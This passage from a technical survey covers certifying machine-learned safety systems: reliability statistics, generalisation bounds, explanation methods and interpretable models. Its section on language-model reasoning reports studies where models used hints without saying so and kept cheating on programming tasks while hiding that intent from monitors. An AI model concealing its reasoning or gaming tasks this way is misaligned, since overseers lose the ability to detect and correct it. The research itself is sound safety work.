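Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure how often each version fails, but they cannot establish that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof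 of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

An input that causes one version of a program to fail is more likely to make another fail, partly because some inputs are harder than others (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). Three networks trained separately on similar images would probably have the same weakness, because an aircraft in haze is hard for all of them to detect.

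Their main argument concerns an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and one chance in eleven of running another 10,000. A good record for the development method adds little confidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, the expected chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

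Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Requirements had become stricter in the meantime. For example, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for an earlier plant. Cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible, but these leave doubt about whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct.

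IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top level but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. Trained models pose a further problem because retraining changes their weights, so the previous version's failure-free hours no longer count directly as evidence of the new version's reliability.

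### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike an observer who knows nothing, a real assessor has read the design, seen the reviews and perhaps checked a proof. Bayesian inference combines the resulting prior belief with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and probabilities chosen for convenience can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90 per cent confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, and the rest of the prior is filled in the way least favourable to the claim.

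Let θ be the prior confidence that the software never fails, and b the failure rate the developer wants to claim. The least favourable assumption puts all the remaining probability just above b, where the claim is false but failures are as rare as possible. After n failure-free trials, the confidence that the true rate is at most b is then at least:

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

An assessor who is 50 per cent confident in a failure rate of 10⁻³ before testing needs 2,943 trials to reach 95 per cent confidence, practically the same as the classical figure. An assessor who starts at 80 per cent confidence needs 1,558 trials, and one who starts at 90 per cent needs 747.

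Prior evidence can thus save three quarters of the testing, which is useful at level C or D. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, about 750 million hours of testing still remain. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that only an assessor who is already almost convinced can do without the tests. In their example, an assessor who requires a median time to failure of a million hours and tests for a thousand must practically believe before testing that the system meets the requirement.

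The method helps more with predictions over a long service life. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the software has no dangerous fault, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it never fails, however long the fleet flies. An observer with no prior knowledge who had seen a million failure-free hours would give the software a 1 in 91 chance of surviving the next 90 million. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection", not for any particular failure rate.

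Starting from confidence that software is perfect suits inference code much better than learned weights, since nobody expects perfection from a detector that may miss 5 per cent of aircraft. An assessor could start instead from confidence that it fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, but would need evidence for that figure, which reviewers cannot get by inspecting the weights. Even for conventional systems, such confidence may be misplaced. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

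### From errors per image to failures per flight

A camera delivers many images a second, so a low error rate per image can still mean frequent errors. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) calculated that a model processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers of the time misclassified more than one image in a hundred. But the calculation counts every wrong image as a failure, whereas a system can miss an object only when one is present, and most systems combine several images before they act.

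Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes both facts into account. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, and the derivation runs from the safety target down to the network:

1. The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
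2. Taxiing speed, braking distance and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images in which to find the sign.
3. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails after 7 or more misses.
4. If the network misses each image independently with probability q, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, i) qⁱ(1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
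5. This sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

If misses were independent, a network that misses one image in ten would therefore be good enough, which is a far easier target than Lohn's. But Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose that low sun makes the network miss 90 per cent of the images on 1 per cent of approaches, and that it misses 9.2 per cent on the others. The average is still one image in ten, but the system overlooks about one sign in a hundred, 50 times the limit. If the network always either detected the sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, the system would overlook one sign in ten.

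Pai answers that the formula is for setting the requirements and that developers must not use it to verify them. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, but the low-sun example shows that the per-image requirement does so only if the images are independent. The requirement per taxi operation, also in the paper, is the one that protects the aircraft, and a developer can test it directly. Showing a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, at different signs and in different weather, and 15,000 images from a few hundred approaches would not be enough.

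Unlike misses, false alarms can occur in any image. At ten images a second, a detector processes 18,000 images on a half-hour car trip. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the brakes for no reason, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent. Correlation helps here, because if the false detections come in runs of ten, the car makes only about a tenth as many false stops. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them. For example, accepting a sign after four detections instead of six would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

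The last step is to multiply the chance of failure per encounter by the frequency of encounters. If a car needs emergency braking once in 10,000 trips, and the system fails in one of every 1,000 such cases, the hazard arises once in 10 million trips. It arises less often if a driver or monitor catches some of the failures.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, how far a model's error rate on all the inputs it may meet can differ from the rate that the developer measured. Cima and colleagues list generalisation among the main subjects of EASA's first project with Daedalean. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples, the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this probability below δ, the developer needs:

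n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai applies the formula to the sign detector. The required miss rate of 0.1 is 0.024 below the highest tolerable rate, and Pai sets ε to half this gap, 0.012, as a safety margin. With δ = 10⁻³, the developer needs 26,393 independent images. The formula holds for any distribution of inputs, but this generality requires many images, and making ε ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many.

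The calculation requires a finished model and test images that were not used in training, because training adjusts the weights to fit the training images. A bound based on training data has to cover every network that training could have produced. If there are N of these, ln(2N/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million training images, ε is about 3.3, which means the error rate on new inputs is at most 330 percentage points above the rate in training. This bound is useless because no error rate exceeds 100 per cent. Reducing ε to 0.012 would take about 77 billion images.

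The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst network the weights could encode, including one that has memorised every training image and learned nothing else. Tighter bounds account for which networks training is likely to produce, but a separate test set is a simpler way to get a usable figure.

### A statistical certificate for black-box models

Levy and Perl want to turn such measurements into a certificate that needs no access to a model's weights. A public authority would first fix the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the model must withstand, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. The developer would then run two existing tools, RoMA for single images and gRoMA for a whole category such as "pedestrian":

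1. RoMA takes an image that the model classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies of it.
2. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong class.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and tries to rescale them if they do not.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often a wrong class would exceed the permitted confidence.
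5. gRoMA repeats this for many images of the category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The result bounds how often random disturbances turn correct answers into wrong ones, but not how often the model errs without them, because the procedure starts only from images that the model already gets right. A detector that overlooks one pedestrian in twenty in good conditions could still get a perfect score. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks.

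Fitting a curve saves a lot of testing, but it extends the result to events that nobody has observed. Suppose the scores for 1,000 copies average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the limit is 0.5. The limit is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal curve gives about one failure in a billion. If one disturbance in 10,000 actually makes the network fail, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 copies will contain such a disturbance. The curve will then still fit, but the true failure rate will be 100,000 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow weakness of this kind, and that an unsafe system can be certified as a result.

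In the reported tests, RoMA came within 1 per cent of the exact answer on the small ACAS Xu networks in under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA can estimate the rate of common failures, but no evidence that it can do so for very rare ones. In a test on text with typing errors, its estimate was off by up to 0.17 percentage points, more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

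Their case study of an emergency braking system nevertheless uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. It describes the procedure but doesn't give a measured failure rate or the number of images tested. It also compares an hourly limit with a probability per disturbed image without converting one into the other. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. A margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images, so the proposal is practical for modest limits. Its other advantages are that the authority must publish an acceptable failure rate before anyone runs the test, and that an independent body can repeat the test.

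The certificate lapses when conditions move outside the specified disturbances, and Levy and Perl require a new test after any material update to the model. A change in conditions is hard to notice while the system is in service. Lohn found that image classifiers lose accuracy gradually as inputs depart from the training conditions, so there may be no sudden breakdown to alert the operator.

A failure rate can also become wrong if difficult conditions become more common, even when every condition stays within the certified range. Suppose a detector fails on one image in 1,000 in strong glare and on one in 100,000 otherwise. If glare affects 1 per cent of driving, the detector fails on about one image in 50,000 overall. In a sunnier region where glare affects 10 per cent, it fails about five times as often. A developer who has separate results for each condition can calculate the new rate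 without repeating the tests.

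## Explanations of individual outputs

A regulator can learn from a failure rate how often a detector misses an aircraft, but not what in the image caused a particular miss. Post-hoc explanation methods, which work on a trained model, address that second question. Tambon and colleagues found far more research on these methods than on models that people can read directly. They also identified the main difficulty for certification, which is that nobody has a true explanation of a black box's decision to compare with the one a method produces.

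### How the main methods work

A gradient heat map shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. The method takes the model's weights and one example, and returns one number for each input value in that example. In the braking network, at a closing speed v of 15 metres per second and a gap d of 30 metres, only the first neuron is active, so the score is 3v − d − 6. The score rises by 3 for each extra metre per second and falls by 1 for each extra metre of gap. For an image, the method calculates this number for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest values.

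These numbers hold only very close to the chosen input. At the same speed and a gap of 50 metres, both neurons output 0, so both gradients are 0 and the map is blank, although the car would brake if the gap shrank below 39 metres. Other heat maps come from masking, in which software searches for the smallest group of pixels that keeps the model's confidence high when the rest are hidden, or the smallest group whose removal destroys that confidence. Tambon and colleagues warn that this search closely resembles an attacker's search for a misleading image, so it may select pixels that mean nothing to a person.

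LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs no access to the weights. It runs the model f on many variations z of the original input and fits a simple linear formula g to the results by minimising this quantity:

average of (f(z) − g(z))² over the sampled inputs z

The weights in g are the explanation, and they depend on how far the samples reach from the original input. For example, the original gap might be 40 metres, with the closing speed held at 15. If the samples are spread evenly over gaps from 35 to 45 metres, LIME's weight for the gap is −1. If they are spread evenly from 15 to 65 metres, the weight is about −0.65, because the score stops changing above 45 metres.

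Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the inputs as players and the output as the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have reference values, or an average over many reference cases. With n inputs, the share of input i is:

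φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. In effect, the formula switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages each input's contribution over all possible orders.

For the braking network, suppose the reference case has a closing speed of 10 and a gap of 40, which gives a score of −6. The actual case is again a speed of 15 and a gap of 30, with a score of 9. Changing the speed first adds 5, and then changing the gap adds 10. In the other order, the gap adds nothing and the speed adds 15. Each input's share is its average over the two orders, so the speed gets 10 and the gap gets 5, which add up to the whole difference of 15. With a reference gap of 60 metres, each share would be 7.5. An exact calculation for n inputs involves 2ⁿ sets of inputs, so for images the software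 has to estimate the shares.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. The same hard stop would not have happened if the gap had been 9 metres longer, or if the closing speed had been 3 metres per second lower. The developer has to decide how to weigh metres against metres per second to determine which change is smaller.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What the result depends on |
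|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat map | Weights and one input | Sensitivity to each input | The exact point chosen |
| LIME | One input and permission to query the model | Weights of a simple formula | The range and spread of the samples |
| Shapley values | One input, reference cases and permission to query the model | A share of the output for each input | The reference cases |
| Counterfactual | One input and permission to query the model | A changed input with a different decision | The measure of distance |

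*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP also assume that the inputs vary independently. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, so both methods may query the model on images that no camera would produce.

### Uses in a certification project

An explanation can expose a spurious cue, a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. Tambon and colleagues describe a detector for electric charging posts whose heat maps showed that it gave a lot of weight to pedestrians in the background. The engineers added training images with pedestrians and no charging post. Test results alone might have revealed that the detector failed, but the heat maps helped the engineers see what data to collect.

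Explanations can also direct further tests. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second and a gap of 1,000 metres, the braking network brakes, and the gradient is 2 for the speed and 0 for the gap. An engineer who learns that the gap had no influence on a hard stop will test other cases at long range and soon find the false braking above 23 metres per second. But a developer who explains only typical stops won't find the fault, because the explained output must come from that region.

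After an incident, the same methods can help investigators form hypotheses about the cause. Delseny and colleagues also expect that precise explanations could give an authority confidence in a design. In 2021, however, they found no concrete way to produce evidence that an explanation is correct. They suggested reconstructing a causal model or attaching a measure of confidence to each explanation.

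Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compare explanation to structural inspection and want regulators to rely on understanding as well as measured performance. Engineers would check explanations against physical laws, observe how they change under extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

The check against physics suits models with measurable inputs. Engineers would recognise a mistake if a longer gap made the braking network more likely to brake, but no comparable law determines which pixels should matter when a model identifies a runway. Vinuesa and colleagues present an argument but no trial certification, and they concede that explanations can be illusory and themselves need rigorous validation.

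### EASA's objectives for development and investigation

EASA separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operation from those that engineers, authorities and accident investigators need before and after it. Issue 02 of its concept paper sets nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, for the second kind of explanation. EASA expects these objectives to apply to AI with any degree of autonomy, and the amount of work required of the developer to depend mainly on the severity of a failure.

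The first three objectives concern explanation methods. The developer lists who needs explanations and their expertise, describes what each group needs, and chooses methods to meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Post-hoc methods can do little to support that last claim because they explain one output at a time.

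EASA therefore also mentions methods that describe the model as a whole, such as finding the images that most strongly activate a neuron. It calls its list of methods illustrative and expects research to change the list. It requires learning assurance first because it considers explaining a model impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

The other six objectives require no explanation method. The system must indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04) and monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence (EXP-05 to EXP-07). It must also record the results of that monitoring (EXP-08) and the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). The recordings support the operator's safety management, the developer's checks for changing conditions, and official accident investigations.

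Investigators must be able to use the recordings to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with its user. Recording starts automatically, no later than when the system begins operating. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power, and investigators must have the tools to decode them. A camera system that stores ten images a second at one megabyte each would fill 36 gigabytes an hour.

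Good recordings may be more useful to an investigator than any heat map. Because the weights are frozen, the investigator can reproduce the error by running the recorded images through the same program on the same type of computer. If the investigator suspects glare, removing it from an image and running the program again shows directly whether it affected the output.

### Interviews with certification experts

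In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts about whether explanation methods help in certification. The interviews took place between January and March 2024. The experts all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and had experience of both AI and certification, though in different proportions. Two researchers agreed on a scheme for sorting the answers by theme.

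The interviewees reported that explanations had helped them find errors, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand data. Projects failed when the intended readers could not understand the explanations, when experts had no time to study them, or when repeated runs gave different results. Many interviewees used SHAP because it is free and easy to apply, although they knew of published criticism and doubted its reliability. They also said that different methods sometimes explain the same decision differently, and that nobody can then tell which explanation is right.

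Some experts expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because performance thresholds matter more or because explanations of complex models cannot be robust or complete. Others, especially those who had used explanation methods successfully, wanted to include explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods can be "at most a helpful asset" in certification.

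Two interviewees questioned whether certifiers could trust explanations submitted as evidence. A certifier normally checks whether the manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and assumes that it describes the real product. But a manufacturer that submits a heat map may unknowingly supply false evidence, and a dishonest one could produce almost any explanation it liked, even with established methods. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible, or certifiers would have to examine how each explanation was made.

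Fresz and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, and the interviews record opinions rather than how many defects each method caught. The interviews are still useful evidence about practice, because most interviewees were cautious about these methods even though they work with them and had good reason to defend them.

### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, though an explanation can look convincing without being faithful. For LIME, a first check is the error between the simple formula and the model. Tambon and colleagues advise discarding an explanation when this error is large. A small error does not prove that the explanation is faithful, because several formulas may each fit well over their own choice of nearby inputs.

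A deletion test checks a heat map by setting pixels to zero, starting with those the map ranks highest, and recording the model's confidence after each step. If the ranking is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a large area under the confidence curve is evidence against the map. But a photograph with a blacked-out region is unlike any training image, and confidence may fall for that reason alone.

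In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler test. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, which destroyed what the networks had learned. A faithful heat map should then change completely. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that keeps only positive signals, barely did. These maps mostly traced the edges in the photograph, and because edges outline the object, the maps looked plausible enough that a reviewer might accept them as evidence. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still rank the pixels wrongly.

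Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether the output would rise or fall if an input increased slightly.

The position paper *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations even when the prediction is the same. It attributes this instability to approximating a complex formula with a simple one. It adds that anyone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation rather than the model itself.

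That second objection is sound, but an unstable explanation is not always wrong. At a closing speed of 15, the braking network does not brake at a gap of either 44 or 46 metres. Its first neuron switches off at 45 metres, which changes the network's formula, so the gradients jump from 3 and −1 at 44 metres to 0 and 0 at 46. A certifier who required stable explanations would reject these gradients, although they are faithful to the network, and might accept a map that always traces edges.

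*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) informally conjectures a more general limit, that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple. If this is right, better algorithms will not make every output of a complex network explainable, and explanations will work best on models that reviewers could almost read directly. The conjecture is unproven, but it is plausible for the braking network, whose explanations are short because the network has only two neurons.

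### Logic-based explanations

Logic-based methods avoid much of this uncertainty by defining an explanation as a guarantee. A set S of inputs explains the output f(x) if:

for every z in the input range with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, f(z) = f(x)

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any member breaks the guarantee. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation, a term that *FAME* (2026) traces to Ignatiev and colleagues in 2019.

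The function f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), where each input is 0 or 1, outputs 1 at (1, 1, 1). If x₁ and x₂ stay at 1, the output is 1 whatever x₃ is, so {x₁, x₂} is a sufficient explanation. Neither input is enough alone, because f is 0 at (1, 0, 0) and at (0, 1, 0). By the same reasoning, {x₁, x₃} is a second explanation. The set {x₂, x₃} is not sufficient, because f is 0 at (0, 1, 1). Both explanations are correct, so a report that gave only one could wrongly suggest that the input left out was irrelevant.

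Finding such a set is a series of verification problems:

1. Start with all inputs fixed at their actual values.
2. Release one input, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask a verifier whether the output always stays the same.
4. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Repeat with the next input until each has had its turn.

Releasing x₃ first leads to {x₁, x₂}, and releasing x₂ first leads to {x₁, x₃}. If the verifier runs out of time, the procedure keeps the input fixed, so the guarantee still holds but the set may be larger than necessary.

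For the false stop at a closing speed of 30 and a gap of 1,000 metres, the procedure can release the gap but not the speed, so the explanation is that a closing speed of 30 guarantees braking at any distance. This logic-based explanation proves the fault for every gap, whereas a gradient of 0 for the gap only suggests it near one point. The reviewer can also compare the explanation with common sense, because it is stated as a sentence.

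Images are much harder: a 32-by-32-pixel image requires 1,024 checks if the procedure releases whole pixels, which takes almost three hours at ten seconds per check. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX, an established tool, does well on medical data but fails on most image-classification cases when the networks have 200 neurons per hidden layer. The paper's proposed method handles more of the image networks, but one explanation can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, and 100 megabytes of text would fill 50,000 pages at 2,000 characters per page.

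*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measured how running time grows with image size and network depth for small networks. VeriX slowed moderately as layers were added, while a method that produces more general explanations slowed much more. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and adds detail only where necessary. This cut computing time by 41 per cent for handwritten digits, 36 per cent for small colour photographs and 56 per cent for traffic signs.

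Larger networks can now be explained under certain conditions. *FAME* reports what it calls the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, on small colour photographs, using approximate bounds where exact methods are impractical. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handles networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but these had been trained to be easy to verify. For a network with tens of millions of parameters, explaining one image still takes about an hour. That is acceptable for an accident investigation, but explaining 1,000 test images one after another would take about six weeks.

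*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) presents a method that takes less than 70 seconds for deep networks that read handwritten digits, because it proves less. It guarantees only that changing certain pixels by up to 55 steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255 cannot produce one chosen wrong answer. A developer could use it to show that such changes cannot make the network read a 1 as a 7, but they might still make it read the 1 as a 4.

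### The dispute over Shapley scores

*Explainability Is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) argues that Shapley scores can mislead because they sometimes contradict logic-based explanations. For example, a system might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and output an alarm level. If x₁ is 1, the level is always 1. If x₁ is 0, the level is 4 when x₂ is 0, but drops to 0 when x₂ is 1.

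At (1, 1) the level is 1, and x₁ alone guarantees it. To calculate the Shapley scores, let every combination of inputs be equally likely:

- with nothing fixed, the average level is (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1.5
- with x₁ fixed at 1, it is 1
- with x₂ fixed at 1, it is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- with both fixed, it is 1

The score of x₁ is ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0, and the score of x₂ is ½(0.5 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.5. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, even though the value of x₁ determines the outcome regardless of x₂.

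The arithmetic is correct, and a defender of Shapley values can reply that the scores measure something else, namely how each input moves the output away from its average. That may interest an analyst who studies a whole population of cases, but it would mislead an investigator who wants to know what caused one alarm. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes changing v(S) to reflect whether the fixed inputs preserve the output. If v(S) is 1 when S guarantees the level and 0 otherwise, the scores in the example become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But calculating this v(S) for a neural network again requires a verifier, so the revised scores lose much of the speed that makes SHAP popular.

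### Reasoning text from language models

A language model can write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. This text is convenient for a certifier because it is in ordinary language and requires no additional tool. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.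 Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may not hold for later ones.

The questions were often easy enough for a model to use the hint without mentioning it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps. In their experiments, models struggled to hide their intentions on such tasks. This supports checking written reasoning for misconduct, but a harmless-looking text does not prove that a model relied on the reasons it gives.

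Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. A certifier who rewarded acceptable reasoning could therefore encourage developers to train models to write acceptable text without behaving better.

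A developer can treat a system's explanation of its output as a hypothesis and test it. If a flight-planning assistant recommends an airport because of the airport's long runway, according to its explanation, the developer can shorten the runway in the data and run the request again. If the recommendation stays the same in many such trials, the runway was probably not the deciding factor.

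## Interpretable models and inspection of a network's internal workings

Post-hoc explanations cover one output at a time, and it is hard to tell whether they are right. A developer can avoid these problems by choosing an interpretable model, whose structure a person can read. Reading such a model gives a reviewer the kind of design evidence that software standards already accept. If the task requires a large neural network, researchers can try to work out what its internal computations do, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. This work has so far produced partial findings, mostly about small models or selected behaviours.

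### Rules, trees, curves and formulas

A rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules, and the first rule whose condition holds determines the output. In a decision tree, each branching point applies a yes-or-no test to the input, and the results lead to an output. Training sets the tests and their thresholds from labelled examples, much as it sets a network's weights. A tree is readable only when it is small. Four tests in a row lead to at most 16 endpoints, but fifteen can lead to 32,768.

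A generalised additive model calculates a separate curve for each input and adds the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A reviewer can plot every curve and check its shape. For emergency braking, one curve would fall as the gap grows and another would rise with the closing speed. The formula cannot express that a wet road matters more at high speed, because that effect depends on two inputs together. Developers therefore often add terms for selected pairs of inputs.

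Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. In one version, the engineer supplies candidate terms such as v, v² and v³, and the algorithm looks for the fewest that fit. From good recordings of a car that brakes at 8 m/s², it should recover the formula v²/16 for the stopping distance from speed v. Vinuesa and colleagues favour such formulas in science and engineering because they need little data and engineers can build known physics, such as the conservation of energy, into them.

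### Review of a three-rule controller

Suppose training on recorded stops produces the following rule list, where *d* is the gap in metres and *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. If no rule applies, the car drives on.

1. If *d* is more than 150, do not brake.
2. Otherwise, if the road is wet and *d* is less than 5*v*, brake.
3. Otherwise, if *d* is less than 3*v*, brake.

Each rule serves a requirement that an engineer can state in a sentence. Rule 1 prevents braking for vehicles too far away to matter, rule 2 allows for longer stopping distances in the wet, and rule 3 makes the car brake when it is less than three seconds from a collision. Five tests achieve full MC/DC coverage:

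| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Road | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | Dry | 1 | Drives on |
| 90 | 20 | Wet | 2 | Brakes |
| 50 | 20 | Dry | 3 | Brakes |
| 90 | 20 | Dry | None | Drives on |
| 120 | 20 | Wet | None | Drives on |

Coverage would show rule 2 as unused if the wet-road test were missing. But the controller passes all five tests and is still dangerous. Rule 1 changes the outcome only above 30 metres per second on a wet road or above 50 on a dry one. At 38 metres per second on a wet road, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 180 metres to stop. Rule 2 alone would start braking at 190 metres, but rule 1 delays braking until 150, so the car hits a stationary vehicle. A reviewer can find this conflict by comparing two lines.

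The thresholds still come from data, so the developer needs the same controls on recordings and labels as for a neural network. Unlike with a neural network, a reviewer can see what the data left out, for example by noticing that no rule covers ice.

### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that developers should use interpretable models wherever mistakes can do serious harm. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because one that always gave the same result could replace it. If an explanation matches the black box nine times out of ten, she argued, users cannot rely on it in a particular case.

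Rudin also denies that making a model readable generally makes it less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once developers have prepared the data carefully. If many models fit the data, she expects at least one to be simple. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Its three rules, which use age, sex and earlier offences, were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 items of information. Both are wrong in roughly a third of cases, so the comparison is a stronger argument against using COMPAS than for using the rules.

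*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, found that an interpretable model could predict which pneumonia patients would die about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The interpretable model, an additive model with pair terms, gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for the random forest. Inspecting the additive model also showed that it dangerously rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients had died less often in the records because hospitals had given them intensive care, but a hospital that followed the model might have sent them home. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the test data contained the same pattern.

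Rudin's argument applies well to a braking controller or to ACAS Xu, which has five measured inputs. It applies less well to camera images, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. Durand and colleagues' objection, that a restriction to interpretable models would give up safety gains, is therefore stronger for runway detection.

### A decision tree in place of a neural network

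A developer can also use a neural network during training and leave it out of the product. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama converted neural policies, which choose an action in each situation, into decision trees. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. The neural network controls the system while the program records each situation and the chosen action.
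2. The program trains a decision tree to imitate these choices.
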